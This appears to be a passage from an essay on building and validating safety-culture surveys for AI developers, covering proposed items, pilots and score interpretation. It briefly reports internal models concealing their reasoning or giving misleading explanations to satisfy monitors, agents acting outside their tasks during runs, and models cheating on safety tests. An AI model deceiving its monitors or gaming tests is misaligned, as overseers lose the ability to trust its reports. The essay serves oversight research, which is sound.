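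Screening questions reduce the number of people who answer the questions that follow. Plemmons and colleagues could use answers to the later questions from only 60 of the 101 people who took their first survey. People's awareness also affects how they answer the screening question. After each laboratory held a 90-minute discussion of its data, members became more likely to say that their laboratory had a plan, although the laboratories had not written new ones. At an AI developer, answering "no" to a screening question could mean that no model had strayed or that nobody had checked.

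The finished item would have detected at least one real failure. OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after the alert in June, so anyone there who knew what the agents were doing would have had to disagree with the item. But answers to it can't show whether an explanation was correct.

### The proposed items

All the items in the table are proposals that no study has tested. The answer options for items about a past event would be "yes", "no", "this has not happened" and "I don't know".

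| Hazard | Proposed item | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models act during training and testing | "The last time a model acted outside its task, the run stayed stopped until someone had explained the behaviour." | Staff who launch or monitor runs |
| | "The last time a model acted outside its task, someone told the security team the same day." | Staff who launch or monitor runs |
| Good test results can mislead | "The last time a safety test went better than we expected, someone looked for a fault in the test." | Evaluators |
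| | "The last time a safety test went worse than we expected, someone looked for a fault in the test." | Evaluators |
| | "Reviewers who dismiss an automated warning about a training task write down their reason." | People who build or review training tasks |
| Companies decide on releases under competition | "For the last release I worked on, evaluators could report their findings without the launch team's approval." | Evaluators, staff who prepare releases |
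| | "The last time a safety check was unfinished on the planned launch date, the launch waited." | Evaluators, staff who prepare releases |
| Agents do much of the work and answer no survey | "Of the last five pieces of work an agent did for you, how many did you check before they took effect?" | Anyone who supervises agents |
| | "Last week, how much of the agents' work that you approved did you lack time to check?" | Anyone who supervises agents |
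| | "My team's project plans include time for checking agents' work." | Anyone who supervises agents |
| Harm falls on outsiders | "After our last security incident, someone checked whether it had harmed anyone outside the company." | Security staff |
| Security restricts what people may know | "I know whom I may tell about a safety problem in restricted work." | Staff on restricted projects and those who work beside them |
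| Some failures cannot be undone | "The last time I took a step that nobody could reverse, a second person checked it first." | Staff who control weights, internet access or public accounts |

The company should report the answers to each of these items separately, as with the new DORA items. Stefana and colleagues distinguish a scale, whose items all reflect one underlying quality, from an index, whose items each cover a separate part of what is measured. An index doesn't need high internal consistency, because its items don't have to vary together. The proposed items are closer to an index, since a team may be strict about stopping runs and still have no time to check its agents' work.

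The agents' message board at OpenAI prompted the item about telling the security team. If several people who answer it watched the same run, their answers all describe one event, so ten "yes" answers may mean only that the team handled that run well.

### Doubting good news

Most evaluators would probably agree with a direct item such as "We question good results as hard as bad ones," because they think of themselves as fair-minded. The two matched items avoid inviting that answer, especially if they appear some distance apart in the questionnaire. Suppose that 32 of 40 evaluators say someone looked for a fault after a bad result, but only 12 say so after a good one. The team would then appear to be checking mainly the results it dislikes. Some difference is reasonable because faults such as software crashes often produce bad scores, but good scores also need checking because a model can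 get them by cheating.

These items can be used beside an established measure from university laboratories, the Lab Climate for Research Ethics. This short questionnaire measures whether members of a laboratory believe their group values ethical research and is committed to it. *Assessing the climate for research ethics in labs* (2022) reports preliminary evidence of adequate internal consistency among 570 postdoctoral researchers. Scores were correlated with an older measure of the climate for research ethics but not with social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. This matters because questions about honesty tempt people to flatter themselves and their colleagues.

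Scores were somewhat lower in wet laboratories, where people handle chemicals or biological samples. The correlation was about −0.20, so the type of laboratory accounted for only 4% of the variation. A company would need permission to use the measure and should then keep the wording unchanged.

The measure would not replace the matched items, because it concerns what a group values, and an honest evaluator can still report a score without knowing that the test was broken. Nobody appears to have tried the measure at an AI developer, where the temptation is to clear a model for launch rather than to publish a paper.

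*Leaving academia*, a study of doctoral researchers, used a more direct format, in which respondents rated how often questionable research practices occurred, from "never" to "almost always". An AI developer could similarly ask evaluators, "How often do people here leave a failed safety test out of a report?" Evaluators may find it easier to admit this about colleagues than about themselves, but some answers would be based on gossip.

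### Pressure before a release

Mills (2026) reported the views of more than two dozen sources in the November Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, employees told Axios they feared their leaders would put profits before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us". People who speak to a reporter may not be typical, so the Axios article can't show how many of their colleagues share the fear.

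An anonymous survey could give a better idea, but an item about the leaders' motives would measure only what staff believe about them. The proposed items concern a particular launch instead. The answers could still mislead, because "the launch waited" would be true even if it waited only an hour. The company could also ask how long the launch waited.

The item about the launch team covers more people than the earlier one, which asked only about those who built the model. At a large company, a separate product team may be waiting to release the model and may have even more reason to want to avoid a delay. To ask about concerns in general, the designer could use a statement from *Safety First* unchanged: "Members of my work team raise concerns they have about team plans or decisions."

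Few employees see both the evaluators' findings and what the company publishes about them. One was David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he resigned, saying that AI companies were not careful enough and that people needed to talk about culture. If only three or four people do such a job, their survey answers can't really be anonymous, so a confidential interview with someone from outside the company would work better.

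Outside testers also feel the pressure. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* cites a Financial Times report that several employees of the British government's AI testing institute took sick leave because of stress. The report mentions their tight schedule for testing unreleased models. A company that relies on such testers could also ask them whether they had time to finish their tests.

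### Time to check agents' work

"I review agents' work carefully" would be a poor item because people have different ideas of what counts as careful. The proposed question about five pieces of work produces a number that the company can compare with its records. The question needs to define checking, such as reading or testing the work itself. Otherwise, someone may count reading a second agent's summary of the work as a check.

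The question about time separates two problems with different remedies. An engineer who had time but skipped the check may need a reminder or a rule. If she skipped it because she had 60 changes to approve that afternoon, her manager has to reduce the load or hire more reviewers. The answers should run from "none" to "nearly all", because a count would be useless for people who approve dozens of changes a day.

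### Concerns that people keep to themselves

Any of these hazards can get worse when someone notices it and stays silent. Health care researchers have written many questions about this but have not settled on a standard set. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* found ten measures of the climate for speaking up about patient safety, eight of which appeared in only one study each.

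The Speaking Up About Patient Safety Questionnaire is probably the most useful model for an AI developer. It has separate questions on how often in the previous four weeks respondents had a concern, kept one to themselves and raised one. *Courageous leadership and nurses' speaking-up' behavior* describes the scale, on which "rarely" means once or twice and "very often" means more than ten times. That study kept the three sets of answers separate because they measure different things.

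*Speaking up about patient safety concerns* (Hoffmann, Schwarz and colleagues, 2022) reports answers to the questionnaire from 118 nursing students in Austria. At least once in the four weeks, 71% had kept a specific concern to themselves and 76% had raised one, so at least 55 students had done both. A single statement such as "I speak up about safety" would have hidden this overlap.

An AI version could use three questions with the same answer scale:

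- "In the past four weeks, how often did you have a specific concern about the safety of a run or a release?"
- "How often did you keep such a concern to yourself?"
- "How often did you raise one?"

The first question is necessary because a team that raises few concerns may have few to raise. The students also chose their reasons for staying silent from a list, and 64% chose fear of a negative reaction. A list for AI staff should add "I did not know whom to tell" and "I was not sure I could share the details".

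For rare events, Hoffmann and colleagues used a short imagined case in which a senior doctor forgets to disinfect their hands. On seven-point scales, the students rated the risk of harm at 5.8 on average but their likelihood of speaking up at only 2.6. A case for AI staff could describe a model contacting an unfamiliar address at night while the person in charge of the run is asleep. Everyone could answer, including people who have never seen this happen, but the answers would show what people expect to do, which may differ from what they would do.

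### What staff cannot report

Staff can't report what an agent did while nobody was watching, and even someone who was watching can be wrong. IBTimes UK, again relaying Axios, reports that some internal models concealed how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. An engineer who believed such an explanation could truthfully report that she had checked the work. The company should therefore rely more on records of the agent's actions, such as its commands and network connections, than on the agent's own account.

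A survey can't establish whether a test was valid either. Giesler and Fabry explain that, strictly speaking, only the conclusions people draw from a questionnaire's scores can be valid, not the questionnaire itself. Likewise, a test of an AI model might support the conclusion that the model can find security flaws, but not that it will stay inside a sealed environment. If 20 evaluators trust the test, the company learns about their opinions, not about whether the test is valid. OpenAI learned more by counting the tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

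As with filters, the company has to check system records to see whether its other safeguards are running. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed."

| What the company needs to know | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| What agents did during a run | Logs of commands, file changes and network connections |
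| Whether a test measured what it was meant to | Proof that each task has a solution, and results on new tasks |
| Whether a safeguard was running | The history of changes to system settings |
| How long someone spent on an agent's work | Times at which the reviewer opened and approved it |
| Whether anyone altered the evaluators' findings | Saved versions of the report, with the names of editors |
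| Whether outsiders came to harm | Searches of old test logs, and reports from the organisations affected |

These records also have gaps. A reviewer may leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it, and no log contains a concern that someone decided not to mention. The company should compare survey answers with records only for whole teams, because matching them to individuals would end the survey's anonymity and give people a reason to overstate how much they check.

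## Testing the questionnaire and reading its scores

Nobody has yet answered the items proposed above, so a company that wants to use them has to test them first. It should begin with interviews, because an interviewer can discover a badly worded item in an afternoon. If the company discovers the problem only after the survey, it has to throw away everyone's answers to that item.

### Asking staff what each item means

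In a one-on-one interview, an employee reads an item aloud, explains it in their own words, answers it and says what event they had in mind. About a dozen interviews will usually reveal the worst problems with the items, if they include researchers, engineers, policy staff and contractors.

Engineers could interpret "can" differently in the item "Anyone on my team can pause a run that looks unsafe without asking permission first." One might agree because everybody's account has a stop button, while another might disagree because the last person to press it had to justify herself to a director. Both readings are reasonable, but if the first engineer answered 7 and the second answered 2, they would be answering different questions. The designer could write "is allowed to pause" instead and test the new wording on people who have not seen the old one.

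The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used a quicker method. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how FAA researchers started with over 700 items from existing questionnaires and kept about 300 that fitted an international model of safety culture. Outside experts then rated how well each item measured what it was supposed to, which cut the list to 146. Finally, representatives of the FAA's departments rated from 0 to 10 whether their colleagues could understand and answer each item. The researchers dropped items that averaged below 7, which left 75. This method removes confusing items, but it would probably not have caught the problem with "can", because both engineers would have found the item clear.

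### Running a pilot

A pilot gives the questionnaire to a small part of the workforce and can reveal problems with how staff are invited to take it. In early 2025, Bach, Pedersen and colleagues surveyed staff in two countries at DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, using 62 items on cybersecurity, and then interviewed 30 people (*When Technology Isn't Enough*, 2025). In one country 67% of those invited responded, but in the other only 30% did. The second country had a rule against links in emails, and some employees mistook the invitation for a phishing attempt. Staff at an AI developer who have been told to distrust unexpected links may well do the same.

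For the full survey, the organisers put the questionnaire on an internal platform that employees already used. Contractors couldn't access the platform, so the organisers sent them a link and the name of someone who could confirm that the link was genuine.

Bach and colleagues used interviews to explain the scores. They found that staff would take a concern to their line manager but often didn't know what happened to it. They also found that contractors did not always receive official computers and had limited access to training. Without knowing this, a reader could mistake contractors' low scores for carelessness.

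The company should analyse the pilot data as well as collect them, because mistakes can occur during analysis. The FAA asked respondents to rate its survey from 1 to 5, with a further option for "NA/Don't know". Worthington and colleagues report an average of 1.09 and a standard deviation of 1.02 for whether the survey was unnecessarily complex. With that average, the standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 5 could be at most about 0.59. The most likely explanation is that the analysts counted "don't know" as zero. If they did, the average of 2.67 for whether managers would make meaningful improvements based on the survey is probably too low as well. If eight people answer 6 and two answer "don't know", counting those two as zeros lowers the average from 6.0 to 4.8.

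A pilot also shows whether the company can keep its promise of anonymity. Worthington and colleagues warn that results for groups of fewer than seven people can reveal who said what, and the FAA released figures only for groups of eight or more. About 37% of those invited responded. At that rate, a team needs 22 members to get eight responses, and many evaluation teams are smaller. A team of 12 would need a 67% response rate to get eight.

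If each person gets a personal link to the questionnaire, the company can send reminders only to people who haven't answered, but it holds data that could identify them. A shared link avoids collecting that data but lets someone answer several times. The FAA used personal links, had a contractor hold the answers and told staff that nobody at the FAA could see individual responses. Nervous staff will notice that this promises confidentiality rather than anonymity.

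### Do the items belong together?

The next check is internal consistency, for those items that the company wants to average. For six items with an average correlation of 0.50, Cronbach's alpha is

6 × 0.50 / (1 + 5 × 0.50) = 3.0 / 3.5 = 0.86

Four such items give 0.80, so dropping two of them costs little.

Deleting items to raise alpha can remove an important question. Suppose five items correlate at 0.50 with one another, and a sixth, on pausing a run, correlates at only 0.10 with each of them. Alpha is 0.78 with the sixth item and 0.83 without it. The sixth item may be the only one about stopping something dangerous, so the company should leave it out of the average and report it separately, rather than delete it as the usual advice would suggest.

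Companies more often have the opposite problem, because busy managers want a shorter survey. In the summer of 2025, the full version of the cybersecurity survey went to 21,148 employees and contractors, of whom 6,502 responded. Bach and Kaiser (2026), in *Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture*, report that the survey had 35 items on nine topics, with at most six per topic. The alphas ran from 0.23 to 0.67, all below the customary minimum of 0.70. Bach and Kaiser call this a pragmatic compromise, since a longer survey would have taken staff away from work that customers pay for.

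The small number of items only partly explains why alpha is below 0.70. Rearranging the formula for alpha gives an estimate of the average correlation between the items, which can then be used to calculate how many similar items would be needed to reach 0.70.

| Topic | Items used | Alpha | Implied average correlation | Items needed for 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 3 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 5 |
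| Governance | 6 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 7 |
| Email use | 6 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 21 |
| Social media use | 3 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 24 |

Two more items would have been enough for leadership. The social media items hardly vary together, perhaps because someone who never posts about work may still neglect their privacy settings. They are closer to an index than to a scale, and even nine of them, the number in the pilot, would reach a reliability of only 0.47.

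Low internal consistency also makes a score look less connected to outcomes than it is. If the true correlation with incidents is 0.50 and the incidents are measured perfectly, a researcher can expect to observe a correlation of 0.50 times the square root of alpha. That gives 0.46 for an alpha of 0.86, but only 0.24 for an alpha of 0.23. A company could wrongly conclude that its survey predicts almost nothing.

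If staff have only ten minutes for the questionnaire, an AI developer would do better to cut whole topics than to leave every topic with two or three loosely related items. The FAA instead saved time by showing each respondent two randomly chosen items on each of ten topics, so all 75 items got answers although nobody saw more than 20. The typical respondent finished in under eight minutes. Worthington and colleagues say the resulting gaps in the data made it impossible to validate the survey statistically, and they recommend giving everyone all the items next time.

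That conclusion may be slightly too pessimistic for a survey with 2,879 usable responses. On a topic with seven items, about one respondent in 21 would have seen any particular pair of items. That is around 137 people, which is enough to estimate a rough correlation. At an AI developer with 500 respondents, about 24 people would have seen each pair, which is too few.

### Do colleagues agree?

A team's average describes a shared climate only if its members see roughly the same thing. The usual measure compares the spread of their answers with the spread that random answers would produce:

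agreement = 1 − (variance of the team's answers / variance of random answers)

If people choose at random from a seven-point scale, the variance of their answers is (7² − 1) / 12, or 4. A team whose answers have a variance of 1.2 therefore has an agreement index of 1 − 1.2/4, or 0.70. Many researchers accept this as enough agreement to report the team's average. A team with a variance of 3.6 has an index of 0.10.

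The index doesn't show what the disagreement is about. If nine people in a team of ten answer 7 and one answers 1, the mean is 6.4 and the variance is 3.6. A team with five answers of 6 and others of 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 has the same variance but a mean of 4.4. The first team has a single dissenter, who may be wrong or may be the only one who was on call during an incident, while the second team is divided. An analyst who discards teams with low agreement would lose both findings.

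The index can also overstate agreement, because people seldom use the whole scale. If everyone in a team picks at random between 5, 6 and 7, the variance is about 0.67 and the index is 0.83, although the team agrees only on being positive. A high index is therefore weak evidence of a shared view when answers across the whole company are high.

### Do the items mean the same in every job?

The last check is whether the questionnaire works the same way in different occupations. Researchers usually fit a confirmatory factor analysis to each group's answers. They test first whether the same items belong together in every group, then whether each item is equally strongly related to the underlying quality across groups, and finally whether people who perceive the same climate give the same answer to each item, whichever group they are in. A company can compare the groups' averages only if the questionnaire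 passes the third test. In the study of university laboratories that added examples to general items, the questionnaire did not pass this test across different types of laboratory.

Suppose engineers average 5.5 on each of the six items in a scale. Policy staff average 5.5 on five of them but 3.5 on pausing a run, because they have never had access to one, so their overall score is 5.2. A manager who saw only the overall scores might conclude that the policy team has a slightly worse climate, when the whole difference comes from an item that doesn't apply to them.

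The statistical tests require large groups, preferably of at least a hundred people each, and few policy teams are that big. A smaller company can instead compare the groups item by item and return to the interview notes when an item stands out.

### Scores that are high everywhere

If every team scores above 6 out of 7, the climate may really be good. The items may also be too easy to agree with, staff may not trust the promise of anonymity, or unhappy staff may not have responded. The FAA designed its survey for "high-performing" organisations, but Worthington and colleagues don't discuss how to read uniformly high scores.

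Worthington and colleagues' discussion of evasive answers is more helpful. On some topics, such as whether the organisation identifies and resolves problems, more than 20% of answers were neutral or more than 10% were "don't know". They suggest that the items didn't apply to these respondents or that the respondents were reluctant to answer truthfully, and they recommend interviews to find out which. At an AI developer, a high average means less if a quarter of the team declined to give an opinion.

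Next, the analyst should look at the individual items. A team's average can hide low answers to the DORA statement about messengers, just as one person's average can. If 16 people give that statement a 6 and four give it a 2, the team averages 5.2, which looks healthy. The company should therefore also report the share of people who disagreed with each item, which is 20% in this example.

People who don't respond are harder to study. Bach and Kaiser compared people who answered early, in the middle and late, assuming that late respondents resemble those who never answer, and found only tiny differences. This is mildly reassuring, but nearly 70% of those invited never answered. The FAA left out anyone who had worked there for less than a year. A fast-growing AI developer that did the same would exclude many of its staff, including newcomers who can still be surprised by how things are done.

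Outside evidence is the best test of a high score. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares a 2003 survey on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, with two investigations of a very serious incident there in 2004. The survey gave a much more favourable picture than the investigations did. One case can't show how often this happens, and investigators who know that something went wrong tend to find faults. But a board that receives excellent scores should still check them against records, such as logs of the last ten alerts and how long each run continued afterwards.

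### Gaps between leaders and juniors

Leaders usually rate safety culture more highly than the people they manage, according to research cited by Worthington and colleagues. Line managers also scored higher on several topics in the full 2025 cybersecurity survey, and professors were more confident than students in the university surveys. A similar gap at an AI developer would be normal, so how large it is and which topics it affects matter more than whether it exists.

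A gap between managers' and junior staff's scores doesn't show who is right. Managers may know about safeguards that junior staff have never heard of, or they may not hear about problems. Items about particular events help because the company can check the answers. If managers say that concerns get a decision and junior staff say they don't, the company can look up what happened to the last ten concerns. If decisions were made but nobody passed them on, the company can simply start telling staff what was decided.

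A company that publishes one average for managers and everyone else should always say how many of each responded. Suppose managers average 6.0 and everyone else averages 4.5. If managers make up 20% of respondents, the company scores 4.8. If they make up 40% the next year, perhaps because junior staff have given up on the survey, the score rises to 5.1 without anyone changing their mind.

### Changes after an incident

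After an incident, scores may fall because staff have learned of problems they hadn't known about, which makes their answers more accurate, or rise because the leadership has started talking about safety. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) records that the FAA surveyed its safety staff in late 2019, after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Answers given at such a time partly reflect the accident, and only an earlier survey with the same wording could show how much.

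For this reason a company should survey its staff on a fixed schedule. A survey every one or two years is frequent enough, because Worthington and colleagues cite evidence that improvements can take up to two years to appear. After an incident, the analyst can compare answers about attitudes with answers about events. If more people agree that management takes safety seriously, but the number who report that a launch waited for an unfinished check has not risen, the company has probably changed its message more than its practice.

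Small teams' scores also move by chance. With ten respondents each year and a variance of 1.2, a team's average would have to change by about 1.0 to stand out clearly from random variation. With 200 respondents, a change of about 0.2 would be enough. These figures treat the respondents in the two years as separate random samples. A company could detect smaller changes if it could match each person's answers across years, but then the survey would not be anonymous. A fall from 5.5 to 5.0 in a team of ten is therefore only a reason to talk to the team.

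Worthington and colleagues advise managers to persist with a programme even if the next survey shows no improvement or a decline. This is sensible given the delay, but a manager could use the advice to explain away any result. The company should therefore write down in advance what result would count as failure, and after how long. Failure is quite likely, since *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026) reports that many attempts to change safety culture fail for lack of evidence-based strategies.

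Norway's national rail administration put a lot of effort into correcting the weaknesses found in a 2010 safety culture assessment, but the corrective measures appeared to suffer from the same organisational shortcomings they were meant to cure (Rolfsen, 2017, *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*). An AI developer could make this mistake by responding to complaints that nobody answers concerns with a new reporting website that nobody monitors. The questionnaire and the interviews in the 2010 assessment also produced different results, so Rolfsen considers a questionnaire insufficient by itself.

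### The objection that culture can't be installed

Some sociologists would reject much of this procedure. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009), by the anthropologist who planned the long-term study of laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes three ideas of safety culture. In the first, culture is a set of attitudes that cause people to behave safely or unsafely. In the second, managers can engineer it by designing the organisation well, for instance with backup systems, training and decisions made close to the work. Reason (1997), a standard text on organisational accidents, deliberately uses the word "engineered" when discussing how to create a safety culture. In the third, which Silbey defends, culture emerges from what people do together, including their conflicts, and nobody can reliably use it to prevent accidents.

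She objects to collecting individuals' attitudes in surveys and calling the total a culture. This leaves out who has power over whom. It also tends to make safety the responsibility of the people lowest in the hierarchy, who have the least authority to change anything.

Silbey's main example is the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP's own inquiry used surveys and interviews about attitudes, and named tired workers as a root cause. An independent panel pointed out that workers were tired because management relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people. BP had also been reassured by falling rates of personal injury, which were a poor measure of whether the plant itself was safe. Yet she notes that even the panel's report uses the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages.

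*Unsafe at any AUC* applies her argument to AI and rejects the view that engineers can install a culture like an operating system. The paper grants that some team training substantially improves safety by helping people overcome barriers such as rank. Employees need permission to object, but whether a junior employee's objection stops a launch also depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat such objections as decisive, even at a loss.

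Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) warn that researchers who narrow culture to "safety culture" risk losing the analytical rigour that makes the idea of culture useful.

A defender of surveys can concede that the questionnaire measures climate and that a company claims too much when it calls the result its "culture score". *Safety Culture* (2017), a chapter in a handbook of safety principles, accepts that the term can refer either to a tool for improvement or to something real in an organisation, as long as its users make their assumptions clear. The National Academies found that no method of assessing safety culture is perfect and recommended using several together, both quantitative and qualitative.

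The defender can also point out that some items are about power, such as whether evaluators can report a bad result without the builders' agreement and whether the launch waited. A survey made of such items would have suited Texas City better than one about attitudes. Workers could have reported, for example, whether a shift was short of staff the last time someone worked overtime. *Unsafe at any AUC* itself describes a prior commitment that staff could be asked about. Teams that keep large websites running often have an "error budget", an agreed limit on failures beyond which new launches wait. Leaders can override it, but this is made deliberately difficult, for example by requiring a formal review afterwards. Engineers could report whether the limit held the last time a team reached it.

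The objection applies more strongly to the agreement index. Silbey sees conflict between groups with different interests as part of culture, and thinks competing centres of power can make a technology safer. Under the index, disagreement counts as a defect in the measurement. A company can partly address her objection by publishing low agreement as a finding and asking what the two sides disagree about.

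A survey can be criticised as an exercise of power, because whoever commissions it decides what to ask, who sees the results and whether to act on them. Changing the items does not resolve that criticism. The FAA shared some of that control by having both its unions and its leadership approve the questions. An AI developer without a union could give elected staff representatives the same right to approve the questions, and show them the results when the board sees them.
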